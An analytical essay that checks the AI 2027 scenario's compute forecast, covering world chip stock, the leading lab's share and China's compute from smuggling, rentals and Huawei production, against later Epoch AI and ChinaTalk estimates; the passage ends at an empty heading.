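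Reaching the forecast of 100 million H100e in December 2027 would require adding 47 million that year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through the end of 2026 and then stayed level, 2027 would add about 45 million, almost enough. If sales instead kept growing at that pace through 2027, the stock would reach about 136 million. Enverus is less optimistic about the longer run, forecasting production of 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. In Dean's forecast, AI data centres add 33 gigawatts in 2027 alone. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because chips use only about half of a data centre's power. But even if Enverus's central figure for 2030 is doubled to account for this, it is only about 1.5 times Dean's figure for 2027.

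Dean's power figures have been less accurate than his chip counts. He projected 15 gigawatts of AI data centres for the end of 2025, while *Europe 2031* starts from about 30 a few weeks later. Since the two chip totals are close, the difference must come mainly from the power he allowed per chip. He allowed 1 kilowatt for an H100, for example, while Epoch AI's model uses about 1.45 before cooling. OpenBrain's 2 gigawatts in late 2025 would be 13% of Dean's total but only 7% of the total in *Europe 2031*, so shares calculated from power need both figures from the same source.

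### What an error in the stock does to a share

The effect of a wrong world stock depends on whether a lab's chip count or its share stays fixed. OpenBrain's 16% at the end of 2026 amounts to 6.4 million of Dean's 40 million H100e. If the world stock is really 53 million, then either

- OpenBrain still has 6.4 million H100e, and its share falls to 12%, or
- OpenBrain still has 16%, and its compute rises to 8.5 million H100e.

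Dean's method leads to the second result. He forecasts the leading company's share separately and multiplies it by the stock, so an error in the chip production forecast changes the company's compute but not its 20% share. The first result is more realistic over a few months. Labs sign contracts for set amounts of capacity well in advance, and unexpected extra chips go to whichever customers can still take them. Over several years, a lab with fast-growing revenue can bid for some of the extra supply, and its share may recover.

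The ratio of OpenBrain's compute to DeepCent's changes only if the extra chips go mostly to one side. That is likely, because TSMC makes the extra chips and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy from it.

With more chips, the leading lab would also reach a given amount of compute sooner. If the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, a third more chips is equivalent to about four months of growth. If its share stayed the same, OpenBrain would have the compute for its August 2027 research in April of that year.

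## How the leading lab's share was projected to reach 20%

The leading company's 20% comes from a separate forecast of who will buy the world's AI chips and who will use them. Dean starts from OpenAI's 5% share at the end of 2024, or 460,000 of 8.5 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI's reported computing costs implied an average of about 250,000 H100s over the year, and he assumes the number had risen steeply by December.

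For the same date, Dean estimates 360,000 H100e for Anthropic and 200,000 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google and Meta owned far more, 21% and 13% of the world stock, but he guesses that each used only about 30% of its compute to develop AGI, or 6% and 4% of the world stock. Google's AGI work therefore already had slightly more compute than OpenAI. In this forecast, the leading lab is the one with the most advanced AI, which may not be the one with the most chips. Dean uses OpenAI as his example for 2027, but thinks his figures could apply to any of the top three companies.

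### From announced spending to chips

For 2025, Dean starts from the budgets that the largest American buyers had announced. He estimates how much of each budget goes to AI servers and divides that by the price of an H100e. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion. It had spent 55% of its 2024 budget on AI servers, and he expects that share to rise to 70%, or $56 billion. At $23,000 each, that buys 2.4 million H100e.

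| Buyer | Announced for 2025 | Part for AI servers | Price per H100e | H100e bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | 70% | $23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Amazon | $100 billion | 48% | $22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Google | $75 billion | 58% | $20,000 | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65 billion | 54% | $22,000 | 1.6 million |
| xAI | $30 billion, for servers only | 100% | $23,000 | 1.3 million |

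Microsoft had paid about $39,000 per H100e a year earlier. Newer chips explain much of the drop, since a B200 costs about 1.3 times as much as an H100 and does 2.5 times as many operations. Google pays the least because it designs its own chips.

The five purchases add up to 9.7 million H100e. Dean's supply forecast for that year is only 11 million worldwide, which leaves 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, the smaller American firms, China and every other country. That is too little, since in *AI 2027* China alone adds about 1.5 million H100e in the year to mid-2026. In Dean's figures for 2024, the same five companies bought 3.25 million out of 5 million, or 65%, and a jump to 88% in one year is hard to believe.

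Most of the conflict comes from the production figures. Epoch AI's sales data imply that the world gained about 13.3 million H100e in 2025, so the five companies could have bought 9.7 million and left 3.6 million for everyone else.

The forecast was less accurate about the split between buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Google's fleet grew by about 3.6 million H100e in 2025, compared with the 2.2 million forecast, while xAI's compute grew by about 0.4 million instead of 1.3 million. The forecast for Meta was close, at 1.6 million against an estimated 1.5 million.

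No budgets had been announced for 2027, so Dean projects each owner's share of the world's compute from the demand he expects. Microsoft's share rises from 13% to 18% because OpenAI needs more chips, and Amazon's rises slightly to 18% because Anthropic does too. Google's share falls from 21% to 18% because it already has more than it needs. xAI's share rises from 2% to 9%, and that of the smaller American owners falls from 18% to 9%. Dean also expects the leading AI company to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to spend about $90 billion on 6% of the world's compute.

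### From owners to users

Dean then assigns the owners' chips to the companies that use them. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon. Google, Meta and xAI use their own chips. Google puts 90% of its chips into AGI development by 2027 and Meta puts in 80%, up from about 30% each. Other companies rent what remains.

| User | End of 2024 | December 2027 |
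|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, AGI development | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, AGI development | 2–3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, AGI development | 4% | 6% |
| Other users in the United States | 23% | 11% |
| Other users elsewhere | 18% | 11% |

In this table, OpenAI and Anthropic together gain 22 percentage points, while the last two rows, mostly companies and startups that rent AI chips from cloud firms, lose 19. The projected 20% share therefore depends largely on the two labs outbidding the cloud firms' other customers. Google and Meta instead gain share by moving their own chips from other work to AGI.

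Dean's figures for xAI and Meta each contain an error, but neither changes OpenAI's share. He expects xAI to use all of its own compute and mentions no rented chips, yet the table has it owning 9% and using 12%. The user shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to about 104% once Google's, Meta's and China's other uses are included. With xAI at 9%, the total would be about 101%, so 9% is probably the right figure. Dean also gives Meta 9% of the world stock but only 7.5 million of 100 million H100e. The lower figure fits better, because 80% of 7.5% is the 6% in the table.

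### Compounding and the training runs

The leading lab's compute grows for two reasons, and the growth rates multiply:

growth of the lab's compute = growth of the world stock × growth of the lab's share = 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 per year

Over three years, the world's stock of compute grows about 12-fold and OpenAI's share of it grows almost 4-fold. OpenAI's compute therefore rises 43-fold, from 460,000 to 20 million H100e.

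The projected share depends heavily on its annual growth factor, for which Dean uses 1.5 in one place and 1.4 in another. Starting from 5.4%, the share reaches 15% after three years with a factor of 1.4 and 18% with a factor of 1.5. Reaching 20% in that time requires a factor of 1.55. In his summary, Dean therefore gives a range of 15% to 20% for each of the two or three largest labs. His quarterly figures are consistent with that range, with the leader using an average of 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027, or about 17% of the world stock then. *AI 2027* uses the top of the range. At 15%, OpenBrain would have 1.5 times China's compute instead of twice as much.

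The rising share also determines how much compute goes into each of OpenBrain's models, called Agent-0 to Agent-4 in the story. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Leading lab's share | Part used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1 × 10²⁷ |
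| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 1 × 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 1 × 10²⁸ more |

For Agent-1, the lab uses 9% of 18 million H100e and puts 40% of that into training, which is about 650,000 H100e. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, but in practice training uses only about 30% of that. Over eight months, or about 21 million seconds, this gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as in the table. If the lab's share had stayed at 6%, Agent-2 would have had about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than half the projected amount.

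In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures checked its own scenario's predictions for 2025. Overall progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, but compute growth was "mostly on pace". The possible exception was the largest training run. AI Futures' best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it could not rule out a larger run because companies disclose so little.

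OpenAI had enough chips for a run the size of Agent-1's, but it used them differently from the leading lab in Dean's breakdown for 2025, which puts 40% of its compute into training, 30% into serving customers and 5% into research experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half its compute that year on running models, mostly for customers. It also found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A lab's largest training run is therefore a poor guide to its share of the world's compute.

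### The forecast against 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's estimate of 10% to 15% for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is a share of operating compute, so it can't be compared directly with Dean's 9%. The table below uses all chips sold as the basis for both sources. The column for Dean's path in 2025 assumes that each share grows by a constant percentage every year between 2024 and 2027.

| Developer | End of 2024, Dean | End of 2024, Epoch AI | End of 2025, on Dean's path | End of 2025, Epoch AI |
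|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.4% | 5.8% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Google, AGI development | 6.3% | 6.3% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 4.2% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Meta, AGI development | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| xAI | 2.4% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

The forecast was within about one percentage point for every 2025 share and almost exact for OpenAI's. The five together rose from about 22% to 31% of the world stock, matching the forecast of 31%.

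The largest error is in Anthropic's starting compute. Dean estimated 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI estimates 209,000, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Dean attributed much of his figure to a new Amazon cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips. Those chips would be equivalent to about 260,000 H100e, more than Epoch's central estimate for all the compute Anthropic used, so most of the cluster was probably not running yet.

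Despite the close match, the estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, or 6% to 11% of all chips sold. For Google DeepMind it is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so either company may have had more compute than the other. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a leaked memo from OpenAI to investors. According to that memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, though it had spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

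The growth of OpenAI's share of world compute is harder to establish than its size. Using OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e. The world stock tripled, so OpenAI's share grew 1.5-fold, the rate Dean assumed. But an estimate based on cloud spending shows its compute growing from 506,000 to 1.64 million H100e over the same year, which raises its share only from 7.6% to 8.2%. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because OpenAI disclosed them for the end of each year, while annual spending has to be converted into compute at a single date. That preference is reasonable, but one year of growth, which varies this much with the method, is weak evidence that the share will grow at the same rate for two more years.

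The American labs are also close together in the compute forecast, where Google has four fifths as much compute as OpenAI even in December 2027. In the story, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. AI Futures put the real gap between the top companies at zero to two months in early 2026. That smaller gap would be less surprising to someone who had read only the compute forecast.

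### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026

No full estimates of the labs' compute in 2026 exist yet, but spending and power figures give a rough idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If the added capacity consists of chips like the B200, which provide about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, OpenAI will have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e.

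The forecast gave OpenBrain 16% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, or 6.4 million H100e. The world stock has grown faster than expected, and if it reaches 53 million H100e, OpenAI's share will be 10% to 13%. Dean's projection puts it at 13%. The AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario gives a third figure for 2026, about 10% for "a single top U.S. AI lab", which may turn out to be as accurate as the others.

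OpenAI is also paying more for its compute than Dean expected. He projected that the leading lab would spend $12.5 billion in 2025 for an average of 1 million H100e. OpenAI spent about $16 billion for an average of roughly 0.9 million H100e, assuming its compute grew steadily during the year. Dean's tables list two spending figures for 2026, $30 billion and $40 billion, both below Brockman's figure.

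The case for counting Microsoft's service as part of OpenAI's compute has weakened. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the service's revenue after it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026.

Anthropic is growing faster from a smaller base. Epoch AI estimated its compute at 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 it had rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100e, and its main Amazon site had grown by another 200,000. That brings the total to at least about 1.7 million, not counting its other new contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported from the company's stock market filing that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. It had spent $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

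Anthropic's commitments imply much more growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), it owes $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the twelve months after September 2026. That averages about $18 billion per quarter, three times its spending in the spring. If Anthropic reaches 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, it will have nearly as much compute as OpenAI, and together they will have a fifth to a quarter of the world's compute.

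Google DeepMind's share has probably risen less. At the end of 2025 it used an estimated 1.58 million H100e, or 46% of Google's working chips (plausible range 32% to 67%). For the forecast to hold, that fraction must reach 90% by the end of 2027. Google has said, however, that just over half of its machine-learning compute will go to its cloud business in 2026. Some of this runs DeepMind's models for business customers, but much of it goes to outside customers, including Anthropic. If Google still owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and divides it as it did in 2025, DeepMind's share will stay near 8%, compared with close to 12% at the end of 2026 on Dean's path.

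xAI, which became SpaceXAI after SpaceX acquired it, has departed furthest from the forecast. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but after the Colossus 1 deal only about 1.1 million remained for its own lab. From October it was due to rent another 110,000 chips, probably worth about 280,000 H100e, to Google. Dean had expected xAI to use everything it owned. The deals do fit his broader idea that compute moves to the labs with the most demand, and they show that Anthropic can gain share without waiting for new chips.

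### Ten gigawatts in 2027

OpenAI's plans for 2027 are close to the forecast in electricity use. Dean expects the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts in December 2027. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for that year, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an example, which would mean growing 2.5-fold a year for two years.

However, 12 gigawatts would probably not be enough to run 20 million H100e. Dean's 10 gigawatts would provide only half a kilowatt per H100e. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025, and even a B200 needs more than 0.8. If all the added chips were B200s, OpenAI would have about 14 million H100e at 12 gigawatts. With Nvidia's Rubin chips in 2027, and the efficiency Dean expects from them, it might have 16 million. These totals would be 14% to 16% of a world stock of 100 million, or 10% to 12% if the stock reaches 136 million. Counting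 only installed chips would add a few percentage points. OpenAI could therefore meet the power forecast and still have well below 20%.

OpenAI may also build more or less than planned. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI had raised the long-term compute bill it presents to investors by more than 40% between February and July. However, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing changes to its 2027 capacity after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the November elections. This is a single report from a minor outlet, and the changes were only under discussion.

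The forecast that the leading lab will own 6% of the world's compute looks doubtful. Dean thought a lab would start building its own compute once its revenue reached $50 billion a year, which was expected by the end of 2026. Anthropic was nearly at that rate by spring, with $11.6 billion in one quarter. But Anthropic and OpenAI both still rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

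Anthropic has started a programme, Anthropic Direct, to set up its own data centres, but even there its partners provide the sites and it leases the computing capacity. Renting doesn't lower a lab's usage share, but it makes the share less secure. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

### How long a lab's share can keep growing

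A lab can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while other users still have compute for it to take over. Epoch AI calls this remaining compute headroom, and gives a simple example. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, at the top of the estimate for the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share after *t* years is

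20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

At this growth rate, the leading lab's share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. By then the lab's compute can hardly grow faster than the world's total. If four or five labs all grow this fast, they reach that limit sooner because they start with a larger combined share.

For the labs' compute to keep quadrupling after that, the world's chip supply would have to quadruple as well. AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to about triple each year to quadruple the amount of new compute. Two such years would raise annual spending to $9 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

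The headroom is also harder to use than the arithmetic implies. Cloud firms have already promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts, so a lab that wants it has to wait or pay those customers to give it up. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows that a lab can get such capacity, but it is expensive. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

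A single lab has ample room to grow to a 20% share. At Epoch AI's illustrative growth rates, OpenAI's share of all chips sold would rise from 8.7% to about 14% by August 2027 and 15% by the end of that year. To reach 20% by then, its share would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year, as it seems to have done in 2025.

The forecast is harder to meet for the labs as a group. Dean projects that in December 2027 the five American labs will use 62% to 65% of the world's compute, depending on which figure for xAI is right, and China's AGI project another 12%, leaving only about a quarter for everyone else. The labs could not keep increasing their combined share at that pace for even two more years. If wafers then limit chip production, as he expects, the compute of a lab with a constant share would eventually grow only about 1.7-fold a year, half the rate that took the leading lab to 20%. A lab could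 still grow faster by taking compute from its American rivals, as OpenBrain does through the merger in the slowdown ending.

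## How China's share was estimated at about 12%

Dean built China's share from two estimates for the end of 2024. China's four largest technology companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, owned 9% of the world stock. Another 9% belonged to the "rest of the world", meaning owners that were neither American nor one of those four. He assigned half of that to Chinese users, because much of the hardware was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent it or arrange to smuggle it home:

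China's usage share = 9% + (½ × 9%) = 13.5%, or about 14%

The share would be 9% if Dean hadn't counted half of the rest-of-the-world category as China's. The rest of the estimate depends on a guess about who uses data centres in Southeast Asia, and Dean doesn't show how he arrived at one half. He did need to make some allowance, though, because he has no separate category for Chinese owners outside the big four, such as Huawei.

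### The arithmetic for 2027

Dean expects the four companies' share to fall to 8% by December 2027 and the rest of the world's to fall to 5%. The method he used for 2024 would give China 8% + 2.5% = 10.5%, but he puts the figure at 13%. He may have added the whole 5% this time, but he doesn't explain the change. *AI 2027* gives 10% for August 2027, which is closer to the result of the original method. With a world stock of 100 million H100e, the difference between 10.5% and 13% is 2.5 million H100e, more than all the AI chips inside China at the end of 2025.

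Dean's figures for advanced AI are also inconsistent. The 3% share for 2024 assumes that 20% of China's compute went to AGI development, but his discussion of 2027 gives the 2024 fraction as 40% and the share as 2%, even though 40% of 14% is 5.6%. If the right fraction is 20%, China's share of compute for AGI development roughly quadruples by 2027. If it is 40%, the share only doubles, and China was already putting as much compute into AGI as OpenAI in 2024. The 2027 figure doesn't depend on this fraction, because Dean assumes that 90% of the 13% goes to AGI, which makes 12%. Using 10.5% instead of 13% would give 9.5%.

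A constant share is a demanding assumption because China's compute must more than double every year to keep up with the world stock. Dean thought China could do this because he expected the United States to keep enforcing its export controls poorly and Chinese factories to produce large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's.

### Four routes to more compute

The AI Futures Project breaks down the 1.5 million H100e that China adds in the year to mid-2026 by how China obtains them. Its figures cover only chips inside China. They leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, although renting was one of Dean's reasons for adding half of the rest of the world's share to China's.

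The most detailed count of actual supply is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology. The count covers all four routes up to the end of 2025. The table compares the story's assumptions with this count and Epoch AI's estimates.

| Route | New H100e in *AI 2027*, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 312,000 to 480,000 in 2025 |
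| Weaker chips bought legally | 250,000 | Close to zero from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Huawei's chips | 800,000 | About 700,000 from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Chips rented abroad | Not counted | About 1 million in use at the end of 2025 |

The evidence indicates 1.0 to 1.2 million new H100e inside China, instead of 1.5 million. Smaller Chinese designers, which the story's breakdown omits, probably added about 100,000 more.

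### Smuggled chips

The AI Futures Project expected smugglers to bring in 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300s and counted each as 7.5 H100s, which looks too high. A GB300 module has two processors, and processors of that generation are usually counted as about 2.5 H100e each, so the shipment would equal about 300,000 H100e rather than 450,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with the chips that reportedly left the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100e according to indictments and press investigations. Two cases account for 90% of these: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and chips missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result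 to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. This gives an estimate of 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

The other estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where selling such chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers that journalists found by the number of chips each seller probably handled to get 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, or 3% of the world stock, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

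ChinaTalk's median for 2025 is lower, at 312,000, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were from Nvidia's newest generation. A single discovery can change either estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

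The scale of smuggling in the story can also be checked against trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Smuggling on the scale of the story is therefore plausible, although no estimate yet covers the first half of 2026.

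### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American export limits of October 2023. It has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is so fast that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Measuring in H100e therefore undervalues the H20s more than any other part of China's compute.

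In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume. *AI 2027* has Chinese companies buying a million legal chips over the following year, and the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have considered that China might restrict imports.

The same thing happened with the H200, a much stronger chip that counts as one full H100e. In January 2026, the United States started to review H200 exports case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals* (2026), American officials licensed over 879,000 AI chips for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list those chips as approved, not as shipped. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, according to *H200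 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to ship more. If an H200 costs around $25,000, that is slightly under 100,000 chips. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

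Far more chips are waiting at the border. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) put the number in storage at about 600,000. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, so that quarter's sales can account for only a small part of them. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the rest as sold, or the count may be too high. If the count is right, China could add more compute to its stock by approving these imports than smugglers added in all of 2025.

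American export rules can change China's share just as much. The think tank IFP estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China that year. China would then get about 3% of the two countries' new compute. IFP expected the American advantage to shrink dramatically if the United States allowed exports of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer chips designed for the Chinese market.

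### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can legally rent chips that they are not allowed to import. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e, through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years.

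ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1,026,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest source of compute in the count and the least certain, because cloud firms don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up known projects and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

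*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates an upper limit on the compute Chinese companies could have rented. It starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts the chips of companies that don't rent out compute, those sold to China and those reserved for American AI labs. That leaves about 9 million on the rental market, of which ChinaTalk's estimate would be 11%.

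These rentals show that Dean was right to add something for compute outside China, but they don't fit his categories. His forecast counts Oracle as an American owner, so the half of the "rest of the world" that he added wouldn't include Oracle's Johor cluster. Rented and smuggled chips together made up 7% to 8% of the world stock at the end of 2025, compared with the 4.5% he added for 2024.

It is less clear how useful rented chips are for training. According to ChinaTalk, the distance to China makes large training runs impractical, but the training that Alibaba and ByteDance have already done in Southeast Asia is strong evidence against this. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. In a race between the US and China, Congress could also cut off access to rented chips with a single law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill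 that ChinaTalk mentions, is meant to control such access.

### Chips and memory made in China

In 2024, most of China's new AI chips were American. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares about a million Nvidia chips delivered legally that year with a reported 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Within a year, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of China's AI compute, mainly because Nvidia's legal sales had stopped.

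In the story, Huawei produces 2 million of its newer 910C chips in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. If output was spread evenly over each calendar year, Huawei probably made a little over 1.1 million chips in those 12 months. But the AI Futures Project counted each 910C as only 0.4 H100e, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 0.77. The two errors nearly cancel out, so Huawei's actual contribution of about 700,000 H100e is close to the 800,000 in the story.

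Dean's estimate that Chinese chips are three years behind slightly understated the gap. The most powerful version of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began to ship in 2022. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay at three to four years until at least 2030.

China is much better supplied with processors than with memory. Export controls prevent SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Even so, SMIC has plenty of capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts it at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Ascend production in its baseline forecast needs at most 20,000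 a month.

Not every processor on those wafers works. If defects are spread evenly, the fraction of good ones (the yield) falls exponentially with size:

yield = e^(−area of one processor × defects per unit of area)

Huawei appears to have designed the 950 to reduce this problem. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei reduced its pieces to about 400 square millimetres each. If 30% of the larger pieces worked, for example, about 48% of the smaller ones would. Smaller pieces make more of each wafer usable, but they leave each chip with less silicon for computing.

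Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. This was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Its estimate for that year's 1.5 million chips divides them by the memory they use:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of a kind that China can make in quantity | 750,000 |
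| Foreign HBM from the stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

At 0.77 H100e each, the 430,000 chips with older foreign memory provide more than a third of Huawei's 880,000 H100e. To replace these chips, Huawei depends on memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. But new factories have poor yields at first, and other Chinese chip designers want the same memory. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

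This estimate leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include any more of these chips, but the company could change those plans if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stays scarce.

### The CloudMatrix criticism

Dean's section on chip production discusses factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States but none in China. Critics of the forecast called this omission unjustified, since Huawei had made AI chips for years and Chinese developers had trained language models on them as early as 2022. Their case grew stronger a week after *AI 2027* appeared, when Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384.

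The CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks with optical links fast enough for them to work almost like one machine. Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 B200s. At 0.77 H100e per chip, a CloudMatrix has about 295 H100e, compared with 180 for Nvidia's system. Large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, run fastest on many closely connected chips, and the AI research in *AI 2027* depends on them. If Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, China's compute is more useful than the story assumes.

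Defenders of the forecast replied that it does count Chinese chips, but elsewhere. Dean considers domestic production when he divides the world's compute among owners, and the story's breakdown for mid-2026 includes Huawei's chips. The defenders also pointed out that the CloudMatrix costs about twice as much as American systems for the same computing power. The missing section makes little difference to the world stock, since 800,000 H100e is about 4% of a year's output in Dean's model at that point. It matters more for China, because Huawei supplies over half of the country's new compute in the story. Dean modelled packaging and memory in detail for everyone else but did not address where Huawei would get its memory.

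The main weakness of the criticism is that the CloudMatrix showed Huawei could connect chips well, but was not evidence that China could manufacture them in large numbers. When analysts took a 910C apart, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei's next system is meant to connect 8,192 chips, but they can't all communicate at full speed at once. Its performance will depend on Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

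### China's share at the end of 2025

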